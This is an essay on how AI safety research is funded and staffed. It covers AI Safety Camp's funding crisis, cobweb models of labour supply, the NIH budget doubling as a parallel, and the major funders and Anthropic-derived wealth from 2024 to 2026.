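AI Safety Camp, a training programme in which small teams work remotely and part-time on research projects, nearly shut down. According to its funding case, it had trained 251 people in 74 teams over five years. After the FTX collapse, its organisers froze $255,000 in case of clawbacks. In June 2023 they also froze the money for a year's salary for three staff, and the operations coordinator had to leave. The two remaining organisers ran the ninth edition as volunteers, for 130 participants. The $99,000 they had left could only be spent on stipends.

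The organisers wrote in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that their savings were running out and that they would not run a tenth edition without funding. A normal edition would cost $313,000. A minimal one would cost $58,000, which would pay two organisers for four months and give participants nothing. Five donors had offered $7,000 through Manifund, a website where people can fund projects directly, but would get it back unless the total reached $28,000.

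The camp had paid Arb Research, a consultancy, to evaluate it. Arb's preliminary estimate was one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding. For that estimate to hold, a normal edition would have to produce between 10 and 26 researchers. A former participant who now worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had given €5,000. He thought he would quite likely never have entered the field without the camp.

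A critic replied that MATS now attracted the stronger applicants and that recent camps had produced few papers. The critic also thought that counting new researchers was misleading, because a few exceptional people do most of the valuable work. Linda, one of the organisers, answered that MATS could not identify or train everyone worth training. She said the camp took people who could not leave a job or a degree, and that most of its benefit came from what they learned and did afterwards.

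It is hard to tell how much of this trouble came from the shortage. Oliver Habryka had assessed the camp for the LTFF and recommended against a grant because the project leads seemed to him markedly worse than in earlier years, and he was enthusiastic about only a small fraction of them. Open Philanthropy had turned down a brief request in early 2023 to replace the camp's FTX money, and the organisers had not applied to its regular programmes because they thought the camp was a poor fit. But a higher funding bar most threatens programmes like this one, which some grantmakers would fund and others would not. Wentworth had also expected training to become less attractive to funders.

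The organisers eventually raised enough for a low-budget tenth edition, and then had to start raising money for the eleventh. By their count, former participants have taken 43 jobs in AI safety and founded 10 organisations, though nobody knows how many of them would have done so without the camp.

### A plea for funders to publish their shortfalls

According to AI Safety Camp's organisers, most people who heard that the camp had no money were surprised. The organisers believed that they would have received the donations they needed if more people had known. Grant applicants also had trouble finding out how much money funders had. *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency* was written by a grant-funded alignment researcher who had spent about six months asking people whether to continue with research or earn to give. None of them said that the field was short of money. The researcher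 overestimated the chance of getting a grant for a new project and started work before it came through, but the grant never came. The researcher had prepared for this, but would have chosen differently with the information that some people in the field already had.

The August 2023 plea said that Wentworth's post had finally made the situation clear, but that something was broken if a whole field had to learn such things from one post. It asked every funder to publish a short update every few months, stating how many requests it had received, their total value, how much it expected to pay, and how much it would pay if it had more money. Long reports were too much to expect from grantmakers who were already overwhelmed, but even a single line admitting to a severe shortage would help.

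Lightspeed's evaluator answered in the comments with the figures above, and someone from Manifund reported 60 requests in the previous month and $670,000 committed out of $1.9 million. Manifund could have put another $1 million to good use immediately. The LTFF later published descriptions of made-up projects that it would have narrowly rejected, so that applicants and donors could see how strong a project had to be to get funded.

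Outsiders found it very hard to estimate such numbers. One reader of Wentworth's post built a statistical model of the Lightspeed round and estimated that applicants had asked for $2 million to $3 million in high-quality grants, with a range from $25,000 to $25 million. Lightspeed's $5 million would have more than covered that central estimate, but its evaluator had found at least $15 million worth of good projects.

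## Why the supply of researchers and the supply of money get out of step

Someone who started preparing for alignment research in early 2022 saw that funders had more money than good projects to spend it on. By the time this person had taken a course, finished a mentored project and applied for a grant, it was probably 2023, and funders were rejecting work they would have paid for a year earlier. The collapse of FTX made this reversal unusually sharp, but milder versions are common in professions that take a long time to enter. Economists have studied them since the late 1950s, mostly among engineers.

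### The cobweb model

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many Americans feared that the country had too few engineers. Later they heard that it had too many. The economist Richard Freeman thought the delay in training engineers could explain both. *Introduction to "U.S. Engineering in a Global Economy"* (Freeman and Salzman, 2018) dates his idea to 1971. *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (Freeman, 1976) used it to analyse the American market for engineers from 1948 to 1972.

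In the cobweb model, students choose a subject based on current pay but start work years later. The National Academies' *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* goes through the steps, starting with the founding of NASA in 1958. Demand for engineers jumps, but training new ones takes about four years, so pay rises and employers complain of a shortage. The higher pay attracts more students than employers will hire at that rate, so when they graduate, pay falls and people start talking about a glut. Enrolment then falls, and four years later engineers are scarce again. On a graph of supply and demand, the path of pay and employment looks like a cobweb.

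How long the swings last depends on how strongly students react to pay and how strongly pay reacts to the number of engineers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that pay is 10% above its long-run level, each extra 1% of pay brings in 1.2% more engineers four years later, and each extra 1% of engineers lowers pay by 0.5%. After four years there are 12% too many engineers and pay is 6% too low. Four years after that there are 7.2% too few engineers and pay is 3.6% too high. Each swing is 60% as large as the one before, because 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the market settles down. If the product were above 1, the swings would grow. 80,000 Hours' *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* describes the same cycle for people choosing a career, and warns that pay can end up lower than it was before people rushed into the field.

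Petroleum engineering went through part of this cycle recently. After decades of little hiring, demand rose early this century and companies raised starting pay. The number of graduates began to climb within two or three years, and by 2015 it was five times the 2005–2006 figure, according to research that Freeman and Salzman summarise. By then universities were producing more petroleum engineers than the industry was hiring, and a fall in the oil price reduced demand further. Two leading departments, at Texas A&M and the University of Texas at Austin, had tried to limit their student numbers, but other departments admitted enough students to create a surplus anyway.

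Students in the model seem rather naive, since anyone who understood the cycle would avoid a crowded subject. *The Engineering Labor Market* (Ryoo and Rosen, 2004) found that a model in which students partly forecast future demand also fits the data on engineers, so the booms and busts don't prove that students ignore the future. If students look ahead, or if training takes less time, the market should settle sooner.

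In a field that depends on grants, the number of paid positions can change much more than pay does. In 2023, for example, the LTFF rejected a larger share of its applicants but did not make its grants smaller. Counting people and positions is therefore more useful in such a field than tracking wages.

### An invented example

The stock of researchers is everyone who is trained and wants to work in the field, whether or not anyone is paying them. Entrants are the people who join the stock in a year, and the exit rate is the share who leave it. Two formulas connect these numbers with the budget:

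- Researchers next year = researchers this year × (1 − exit rate) + entrants
- Funded posts = budget ÷ cost per researcher

Suppose one post costs $150,000 a year. Donors are expected to provide $90 million, enough for 600 posts, and 600 people enter the field. The budget then falls to $45 million, which pays for 300 posts. After that, the number of posts grows by 25% a year and 10% of researchers leave each year. The table shows what happens if nobody else joins, and if 100 people join every year. All these numbers are invented, and the results are rounded.

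| Year | Budget | Funded posts | Researchers, no entrants | Gap | Researchers, 100 entrants a year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $45 million | 300 | 600 | 300 unfunded | 600 | 300 unfunded |
| 1 | $56 million | 375 | 540 | 165 unfunded | 640 | 265 unfunded |
| 2 | $70 million | 469 | 486 | 17 unfunded | 676 | 207 unfunded |
| 3 | $88 million | 586 | 437 | 149 posts empty | 708 | 122 unfunded |
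| 4 | $110 million | 732 | 394 | 339 posts empty | 738 | 5 unfunded |
| 5 | $137 million | 916 | 354 | 561 posts empty | 764 | 152 posts empty |

The surplus of researchers ends in year 3 if nobody enters the field, but lasts until year 5 if 100 people enter each year. It lasts that long even though the budget is growing fast and has almost regained its expected level by year 3. The new entrants also nearly double the total time people spend without funding, from about 480 person-years to about 900.

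If recruitment stops, by year 4 the field has 732 posts and only 394 people to fill them. Funders would again complain that they cannot find good researchers, and newcomers who believed them would start the next rush.

The results depend heavily on how fast the money returns, and also on how many researchers leave each year. If posts grew by 10% a year instead of 25%, the surplus would end in year 4 if nobody joined, but last until year 12 if 100 people joined each year. If 20% of researchers left each year and nobody joined, the surplus would be gone by year 2, but in year 3 there would be 586 posts for 307 people.

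In the example every researcher can do every job, but in reality several juniors may lose the supervision they need when a senior researcher leaves. People without funding also leave no faster in the example than people with it, when someone with no income is actually more likely to quit.

A field can also run short of openings for newcomers without any cut in its budget. Openings arise when people leave and when the field adds posts, as in the simulation of university faculty in *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering professors*. A field with 600 filled posts, an exit rate of 10% a year and growth of 25% a year would need 60 people as replacements and 150 for new posts, or 210 in all. If growth stopped, it would need only the 60. Training programmes that had expanded to supply 210 people a year would then produce 3.5 for every opening, even though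 donors were spending as much as before.

### The doubling of the US medical research budget

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, went through something like this. Congress doubled its budget from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003, and then growth almost stopped. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) describes the doubling as a surprise to the researchers it affected.

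Even during the boom, grants did not become easier to get. Between the late 1990s and 2003, the number of new research project grants rose by 47% and applications rose by 43%, so the success rate stayed at about 30%. Doctoral admissions in the biomedical sciences rose by 23% in five years, and many of those students were still working on their doctorates when the budget stopped growing. The figures below come from the NIH data book for 2017.

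| Year | Applications for research project grants | Grants awarded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 24,151 | 7,518 | 31% |
| 2003 | 34,710 | 10,393 | 30% |
| 2006 | 45,688 | 9,128 | 20% |
| 2013 | 49,581 | 8,310 | 17% |
| 2017 | 54,005 | 10,123 | 19% |

The success rate fell by a third in three years, even though spending on these grants rose from $13.7 billion in 2003 to $14.7 billion in 2006. Most NIH grants run for several years, so the agency had to keep paying for those it had awarded during the boom. These payments rose from $10.0 billion to $11.1 billion, while the money for new and renewed grants fell from $3.5 billion to $3.4 billion. Inflation also reduced the value of NIH funding, which in constant dollars was 21.7% lower in 2013 than in 2003, according to *Physician-scientists in the United States at 2020*.

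More money later helped only a little. In 2017 NIH made almost as many awards as in 2003, but it received 56% more applications, so the success rate fell from 30% to 19%.

Applications are an imperfect measure of how many scientists want money, because people apply more often when they expect to be refused. Much of the rise in applications after 2003 was for a small exploratory grant. For the R01, the standard grant for an independent researcher, applications rose by 19% between 2003 and 2006 and awards fell by 19%, so the two changes contributed about equally to the lower success rate.

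The doubling doesn't explain the whole decline either. The National Science Board's *NIH and NSF research grant applications and funding success rates* (2018) shows that success rates also fell at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which mostly funds research outside medicine. The NSF's rate fell from 27% to 20% between 2001 and 2005, because applications rose by 37% while the number of awards stayed about the same. The success rate for NIH's standard grants fell from 32% to 23% over the same years. Something other than the NIH boom was evidently increasing the demand for grants across American science.

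Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues (2014), in *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws*, blame a belief, common since the Second World War, that research budgets would always grow quickly. They say grant success rates had fallen into the "low teens", though NIH's own overall figures are higher. Their figures on young scientists are harder to dispute. More than 40,000 people held postdoctoral posts, the temporary research jobs that follow a doctorate, and the number was still rising. Scientists were on average 37 when they got their first tenure-track job, one that can become permanent, and nearly 42 when they received their first NIH grant. New investigators waited four or five years for federal funding, compared with one year in 1980. Because that comparison starts in 1980, some of the change may have come long before NIH's budget doubled.

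The evidence on postdoctoral researchers is closer in time to the boom. Hur and colleagues compared surveys from 1995, 2001 and 2003 and found that people stayed in these posts longer after the budget rose, with no significant change in how much they published. Some of the new money may have paid people to wait for permanent jobs. Many of the additional postdoctoral researchers had trained abroad, because American universities could not produce doctorates quickly enough.

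### Why students kept coming

In the cobweb model, bad job prospects should eventually discourage students. Alberts and colleagues say this did not happen in biomedical research. Foreign applicants often had worse prospects at home, and the work itself attracted people. Professors also kept recruiting because students and postdoctoral researchers do most of the laboratory work.

*Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) tested whether students look ahead. It compared enrolment in biomedical graduate programmes with scientists' pay relative to alternative careers, both in the year students enrolled and six years later, when they might expect to graduate. A 1% rise in relative pay in the year of enrolment was associated with about 3.4% more new students, but neither pay nor job growth six years later was clearly related to enrolment. This supports the cobweb model only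 weakly, because the test had eight yearly observations, too few to rule out some foresight.

They also found that each extra student NIH supported was associated with about one additional new student that same year. A professor with a larger grant can offer more places to students, who may accept them without any view of the job market in six years. NIH was therefore increasing both the demand for scientists and their future supply.

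Ghaffarzadegan, Xue and Larson (2013), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, express this surplus using R0, the basic reproductive number from epidemiology. R0 normally means the number of people one infected person infects, but here it means the number of doctoral students one professor produces in a career. If the number of professors stays constant, one of those graduates can eventually take over the professor's post, and the rest have to do something else.

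*A Note on PhD Population Growth in Biomedical Sciences* (Ghaffarzadegan, Hawley and colleagues, 2014) estimates that the United States has about one tenure-track post for every 6.3 PhD graduates in the biomedical sciences. Most of the others find work, but often in jobs that make little use of their doctorate. The ratio varies widely between fields. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* reports that between 2006 and 2021 there were on average 3.7 graduates per post in civil and environmental engineering and 11.2 in petroleum engineering.

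Unlike the cobweb, a high R0 gives a field a permanent surplus of candidates for academic posts. Fast growth can hide this surplus for years, because professors' former students fill the new posts. Once growth slows, the same rate of training produces far too many candidates for the posts available.

### How far this applies to alignment

Nobody seems to have tested these models on alignment researchers. Applying them to alignment means extrapolating from other fields that differ from it in important ways.

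The cobweb model cannot explain why the money disappeared in 2022. In the model, newcomers end the boom by driving down pay, but FTX would have collapsed even if nobody had entered alignment research that year. The model may still explain why so many people were looking for money afterwards. Monthly applications to the LTFF more than doubled between late 2021 and early 2023, as one would expect if people who began training in the good years were now ready for grants. But people who had lost FTX money or could no longer apply for it were also applying to the LTFF, and the monthly totals do not separate the two groups.

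A software engineer can sometimes move into alignment research in months, whereas a biomedical doctorate takes five or six years. Newcomers should therefore respond to a boom sooner, and a surplus of beginners should also end sooner if they learn that prospects have worsened. People who can lead a research team or supervise others still take years to train, so a shortage of them could outlast several surpluses of beginners.

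Many alignment researchers could get a well-paid engineering job within months, so they are less likely than most biologists to spend years in a badly paid temporary post. The exit rate after a funding cut could therefore be well above the 10% in the example, which would shorten the surplus but leave more posts empty when the money came back. But many people enter the field because they think its work is extremely important, and they may keep applying for grants long after a better-paid job is available. It is not clear which effect is stronger.

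The greatest difference is probably in funding. NIH's problems began when its budget stopped growing, and inflation reduced its value over a decade. In alignment, a few donors provide most of the philanthropic money, and any of them can double or halve a budget within months. Looking ahead would therefore help a student less here than in engineering, where students can study public spending plans and industry forecasts, however unreliable. Someone who planned around the FTX Future Fund in the spring of 2022 could hardly have predicted that FTX would go bankrupt that November.

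New funding also takes time to turn into jobs. Funders may first have to find grantmakers, as Open Philanthropy did in 2023, and organisations need managers before they can take on new staff. But a funder can cut funding at once by making no new grants.

The biomedical comparison seems most useful for showing what happens when one funder pays for both training and jobs. Alignment donors fund courses and mentored projects as well as salaries, so a year of high funding creates more jobs but also more people who will soon want one. Because the projects are short, a mentor can also train people much faster than a professor can. A mentor who takes on two juniors a year would pass the biomedical figure of 6.3 in a little over three years, although not all of them would become capable researchers or want to stay. Only a fast-growing field could employ most of them, and its growth depends on the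 same donors.

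## Funders from 2024 to 2026

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna donate mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, advises the foundation on its grants. In early 2025 Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures through Open Philanthropy. Many organisations depended on this money for about 80% of their budgets.

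### Dependence on one donor

In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding many right-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could be sentient, and organisations associated with the rationalist community, an online movement concerned with clear reasoning. The rationalist organisations included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and LessWrong, the movement's main website. An organisation in any of these groups could lose its largest donor even if its work was as good as before, and no other funder was big enough to replace Good Ventures.

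The head of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team defended its record on right-leaning work late that year. He said it could recommend such projects to other donors, who had millions of dollars for them, and that good proposals were scarcer than money. A critic replied that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, and that other donors turned down most of the projects it sent them. The team's head rejected the 95% figure, particularly for AI governance.

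Open Philanthropy tried to support people who disagreed with one another. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen mention two groups it had funded whose studies gave conflicting evidence on whether language models make biological attacks more likely. But this variety doesn't protect any grantee from losing funding if Good Ventures changes its mind.

Even so, spending on technical research was growing quickly. Berger and Oehlsen also mention a call for technical proposals that offered $40 million in 2025, as much as Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants for all of 2024. Such a call describes the projects a funder wants, so researchers without contacts at the funder can see what to propose. By November the technical team had three grant investigators and had handled more than $140 million that year. The team thought its grants did about as much good per dollar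 as when it was smaller, though outsiders cannot easily check this.

Public figures from around July 2026 allow a rough comparison of the funders. The amounts cover only AI safety, and many are guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises other donors | $60 million | $350 million |
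| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| BlueDot Impact | none | $4 million |

By these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about three-quarters of the money in 2025 and would supply a little over half in 2026. Its true share is probably lower, because the table leaves out people who give directly to organisations. The 2026 forecast depends heavily on two uncertain entries. Longview's $350 million is based on the second half of the year matching an unusually good first half, and the OpenAI Foundation had only just begun making grants.

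Coefficient Giving was growing fast, but other funders seem to have been growing faster. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that it might grow a lot but that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

### Public money

The United States cut research funding while other governments were starting alignment programmes. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled well over a thousand National Science Foundation grants and asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by more than half. Congress refused most of that cut. Few of the cancelled grants had much to do with alignment, but some American universities responded to the uncertainty by admitting fewer doctoral students. A doctorate offers some of the longest funding available to a junior alignment researcher, so the reduced admissions may have affected the field more than the cancelled grants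 did.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. AISI later raised the total to £27 million and announced its first 60 grants. More than 800 people or groups applied, so fewer than one in thirteen succeeded. Most projects receive between £50,000 and £1 million, enough to employ a small university team for a year or more.

Much of this money came from private sources. AISI's partners include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences, and public bodies in Britain and Canada. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the total, and says it has no influence over which projects win funding. Unsuccessful applicants could not count on trying again the next year, because AISI says on the programme's web page, *The Alignment Project*, that it is unlikely to run a similar scheme in 2026. It does expect to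 offer other academic grants.

The largest public grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025. The Canadian and German governments gave it C$300 million in September 2026. LawZero is developing an AI system called Scientist AI to monitor other AI systems and keep them within limits. According to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and a large computing facility in Canada.

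This makes LawZero much less dependent on American donors than most alignment nonprofits. But it does little for researchers who want to pursue other ideas, because LawZero will spend the money on its own programme, and a good part of it will go on computers rather than people.

### The large grants of 2026

At the start of 2026, the alignment nonprofit FAR.AI announced that it had secured more than $30 million during 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (a Washington think tank), and a fund backed by the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum. FAR.AI planned to use some of the money to double its research staff. It also hoped that having several funders would help it survive changes in funding. The announcement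 leaves out how much each funder gave, so one of them may still provide most of the money.

In July a new organisation, Resolution, received five times as much from a single funder, Coefficient Giving. Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, was about a month old when it announced the $160 million grant. Berger called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires (2026). Of the $160 million, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs.

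Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution wants stronger reasons to believe that it will behave as intended. Its staff will work on both theory and experiments and use AI to automate much of the research. Resolution says in its launch statement that all of these projects could fail. It pays far more than most nonprofits and universities but doesn't offer company shares, as AI companies do. Resolution will give part of the grant to outside alignment researchers, so it will also be a small funder.

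Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. That was about two weeks longer than the LTFF's median response time in 2022 and early 2023, though the grant was more than 4,000 times as large as the LTFF's average grant.

Resolution accounts for a large part, but not most, of the growth in Coefficient Giving's spending. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building the field. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three.

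These are commitments, and grantees will spend much of the money after 2026. Redwood's grant is about $35 million a year and Epoch's about $23 million. Long grants let an organisation offer people steadier jobs. But they can leave less money for newcomers later, as they did at the NIH after 2003. Coefficient Giving would have the same problem if Good Ventures gave it less in 2028.

It gives two main reasons for the hurry. Its staff increasingly think that AI capable of transforming society could arrive within a few years. They also expect other donors to bring much more money into the field, and want organisations to be large enough by then to use it well. Organisations need time to hire, so money now may be worth more to them than the same amount in two years.

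Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations to make grants faster. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The funder took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who wants to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Less checking presumably means more mistakes, but waiting also does harm if the staff are right about how soon the money will matter.

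### Wealth from OpenAI and Anthropic

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owned about a quarter of OpenAI in 2026, a stake worth roughly $220 billion when investors valued the company at $850 billion. The foundation planned to give away $1 billion during the year across all its causes, which include medical research and the effects of AI on jobs. Its "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, so some of the $250 million in the table would go to work that most people would not call AI safety. The foundation had about two people working on these grants.

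Anthropic's money belongs to many more people. In February 2026, less than two weeks after raising money at a valuation of $380 billion, the company let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion worth of shares. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that would-be buyers had trouble finding anyone willing to sell. Employees who expected the price to rise had good reason to wait, even if they meant to give the money away. If Coefficient Giving is right about the value of early money, charities would have preferred to get some of it at once.

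Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It had sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth from the company. Forbes estimated early in the year that each owned roughly 1.8% of it. On that estimate, the pledges cover about 10.1% of the company. That share was worth about $38 billion at the February valuation of $380 billion, and would be worth $151 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

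The second figure is too high because it ignores dilution, the fall in existing owners' percentage of a company when it issues new shares. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), the founders held about 10% between them at the listing. The listing can explain only a little of the fall from 12.6%. The investor and blogger David Roberts, working from the company's filing, puts the newly sold shares at about 6% of the total (1.16 billion of 18.2 billion), which would have reduced 12.6% to 11.8%.

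Some of the remaining difference may come from which shares are counted. The $1.5 trillion valuation includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, for example to employees. At the first day's closing price, the company was worth $1.75 trillion with those shares and $1.27 trillion without them, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). Forbes may have used the smaller count. The safest method is to ignore the percentages and value the shares the founders hold.

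| Basis for valuing the founders' pledges | Value |
|---|---|
| 1.8% each, at the February valuation of $380 billion | $38 billion |
| 1.8% each, at $1.5 trillion, ignoring dilution | $151 billion |
| Their actual shares, at the last private price before the listing | nearly $80 billion |
| Their actual shares, at the offer price of $83 | $112 billion |
| Their actual shares, at the price of $87.64 on 23 November | $118 billion |

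The figure of nearly $80 billion comes from Sataua (2026), *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. The $112 billion figure comes from *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report carried by KSL. The last line is the $112 billion adjusted for the later share price.

None of the founders has to give any of this. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much or to whom. They also cannot sell most of their shares yet. Their lockup, an agreement not to sell for a time after a listing, lasts up to 365 days, though it releases some of their shares after about 180. Most other holders have a lockup of up to 180 days, so many employees will have to wait until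 spring 2027 to sell or give away most of what they own.

Two pools of shares are separate from the founders' pledges. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a company it owns, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which was worth about $74 billion on 23 November. It has not said when the fund will start paying out. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a scheme in which the company adds one or three shares for each one they pledge. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged $23 billion, which Anthropic would match with another $53 billion. Many of these shares may go into donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend gifts to charities. These accounts have no minimum annual payout, so the money can stay there for years.

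No one knows how much of the founders' money will reach AI safety. If they gave away $112 billion evenly over 20 years and 5% of it went to AI safety, that would be $280 million a year, about a quarter of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. At 1% it would be $56 million a year, and at 20% more than $1.1 billion. Anthropic's own early gifts suggest wide interests. It has promised $50 million to charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, $150 million for a fellowship that places young workers in nonprofits, and $200 million for work on how AI affects jobs.

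There is also reason to expect large donations to AI safety from Anthropic employees. Many of them belong to the same social circles as AI safety researchers, and nearly 30 registered for a single effective altruism conference early in the year. But some critics think that donors with money from an AI company will favour research that suits the industry over campaigns to slow it down. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, describes a possible conflict of interest. Anthropic wants independent groups to check its safety claims and says they must have no financial interest in the company, but Holden Karnofsky, who works there and co-founded Open Philanthropy, has said that its employees could become major donors to such groups.

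The largest estimate in circulation is for all American philanthropy, not just AI safety. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Berger expects wealth from AI companies to add about $40 billion a year to American giving, an increase of about 6% on the 2025 total of $617 billion. This projection comes from a model and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, which OpenAI had not done by late November. The money would go to every kind of cause, from universities to malaria nets. If AI safety got 1% of it, that would be $400 million a year, but the amount would depend on the share prices of the companies that the recipients are supposed to scrutinise.

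### Why the money can fail to reach researchers

A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide assess and recommend AI safety grants full-time. He spent only 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. A broader definition that included managers and advisers gave 70 to 90. If the expected 2026 total of roughly $1.8 billion is about right, each of the 30 to 60 would have to find good uses for an average of $30 million to $60 million that year.

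Besides reading applications, grantmakers look for important projects that nobody has proposed, search for someone to lead them, and help that person set up an organisation. This takes far more time per dollar than deciding on a finished proposal. To make time for this, Coefficient Giving stopped accepting applications through its open call for AI governance projects. Outsiders therefore lost one way to apply for governance funding, in a year when the funder was spending more than ever.

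In the spring of 2026 it advertised for more grantmakers, then extended the deadline because too few people had applied. It expected each recruit to direct at least $30 million in the first year, and said that without that person the money would usually go unspent for another year.

One reader found this hard to believe. He named five organisations that he thought could make good use of another $10 million immediately: Palisade Research, Apollo Research and METR, which study or test the behaviour of AI systems; MATS, a training programme; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. He also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund brings in temporary grantmakers, who investigate for a month or two and then distribute millions of dollars. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if that worked.

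One of its team leaders replied that an organisation might be short of money for several reasons. It might be looking for other donors to reduce its dependence on Coefficient Giving. It might have found new uses for money soon after receiving a grant, when nobody had time to review its funding again, or it might be waiting for a grantmaker to assess its renewal. Or more money might do some good there, but not enough to meet the funding bar. Another reader noted that Coefficient Giving had already supported nearly all five organisations, most of them within the past year.

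Only the delays support the claim that a shortage of grantmakers is the main obstacle. More grantmakers wouldn't help an organisation that wants a different donor, or one that falls below the bar, since Coefficient Giving has the money and has decided to keep it for something better. The shortage is real, but it explains less than the job advertisement implied. The team leader argued more convincingly that new staff would spend most of their time creating new projects, which temporary grantmakers could hardly do in a month.

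The same reader had heard that grantmakers needed at least six years' experience, and worried about encouraging thousands of capable people to apply for jobs that few of them could get. The team leader answered that several people had done well straight after university, but that he could hire only so many of them before he needed more managers. Another reader remarked that the graduates he had named had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. This shortage of managers at the largest funder is much like the one 80,000 Hours described in 2018.

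Grants for individuals have not grown along with other funding. The LTFF, once the best-known source of these grants, said it was in a transitional period in 2026. It had about one full-time worker, warned applicants of delays, and had not published a grant report for a long time. It seems to have been giving around $3 million a year, about half its rate during the 2023 shortage.

Other small funders have filled part of the gap. Manifund made 234 grants worth $6 million in 2025, while Coefficient Giving made 226 worth $400 million. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, began offering quick grants to individuals and new projects in 2026. Manifund, BlueDot and the LTFF together expected to give about $13 million that year, less than 1% of the expected total. Coefficient Giving also pays some individuals to study or change careers, so the share going to individuals is higher than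 this. But someone who wants $40,000 to finish a project will benefit little from the extra billion dollars unless an organisation hires them.

Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in 2026, may change this. Its first funding came from Jaan Tallinn, Moskovitz, the LTFF and others. It uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method, in which several assessors judge the same applications, but plans to run four rounds a year and require less work from everyone involved. The first round closed in late August, with recommendations due two months later. An applicant who misses one round should therefore wait only about three months for the next.

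Groups that lobby governments also struggle to get money from private foundations such as Good Ventures, because American law bars these foundations from paying for election campaigns and makes it very hard for them to support lobbying. Research charities can easily accept Good Ventures' grants, but advocacy groups need other donors. In 2026 a writer on the EA Forum described research charities as having plenty of money and lobbying groups as badly short of it, and urged individual donors to switch to the lobbying groups. Coefficient Giving partly agrees. It has estimated that the projects it recommends to outside donors typically do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' least valuable AI safety grants, because Good Ventures is poorly placed to fund those projects.

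Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, an advocacy group that campaigns for safeguards on AI. But Anthropic is itself building advanced AI, and groups that want to halt that development, such as PauseAI, will probably receive little of its wealth, according to Transformer. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally.

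## Training programmes and hiring from 2024 to 2026

Training programmes grew much faster in 2026 than the organisations that might employ their graduates. That spring, a reviewer of the published evidence on hiring wrote on the EA Forum that they expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish a research fellowship during the year. That is about twice McAleese's count of everyone working in the field in 2025.

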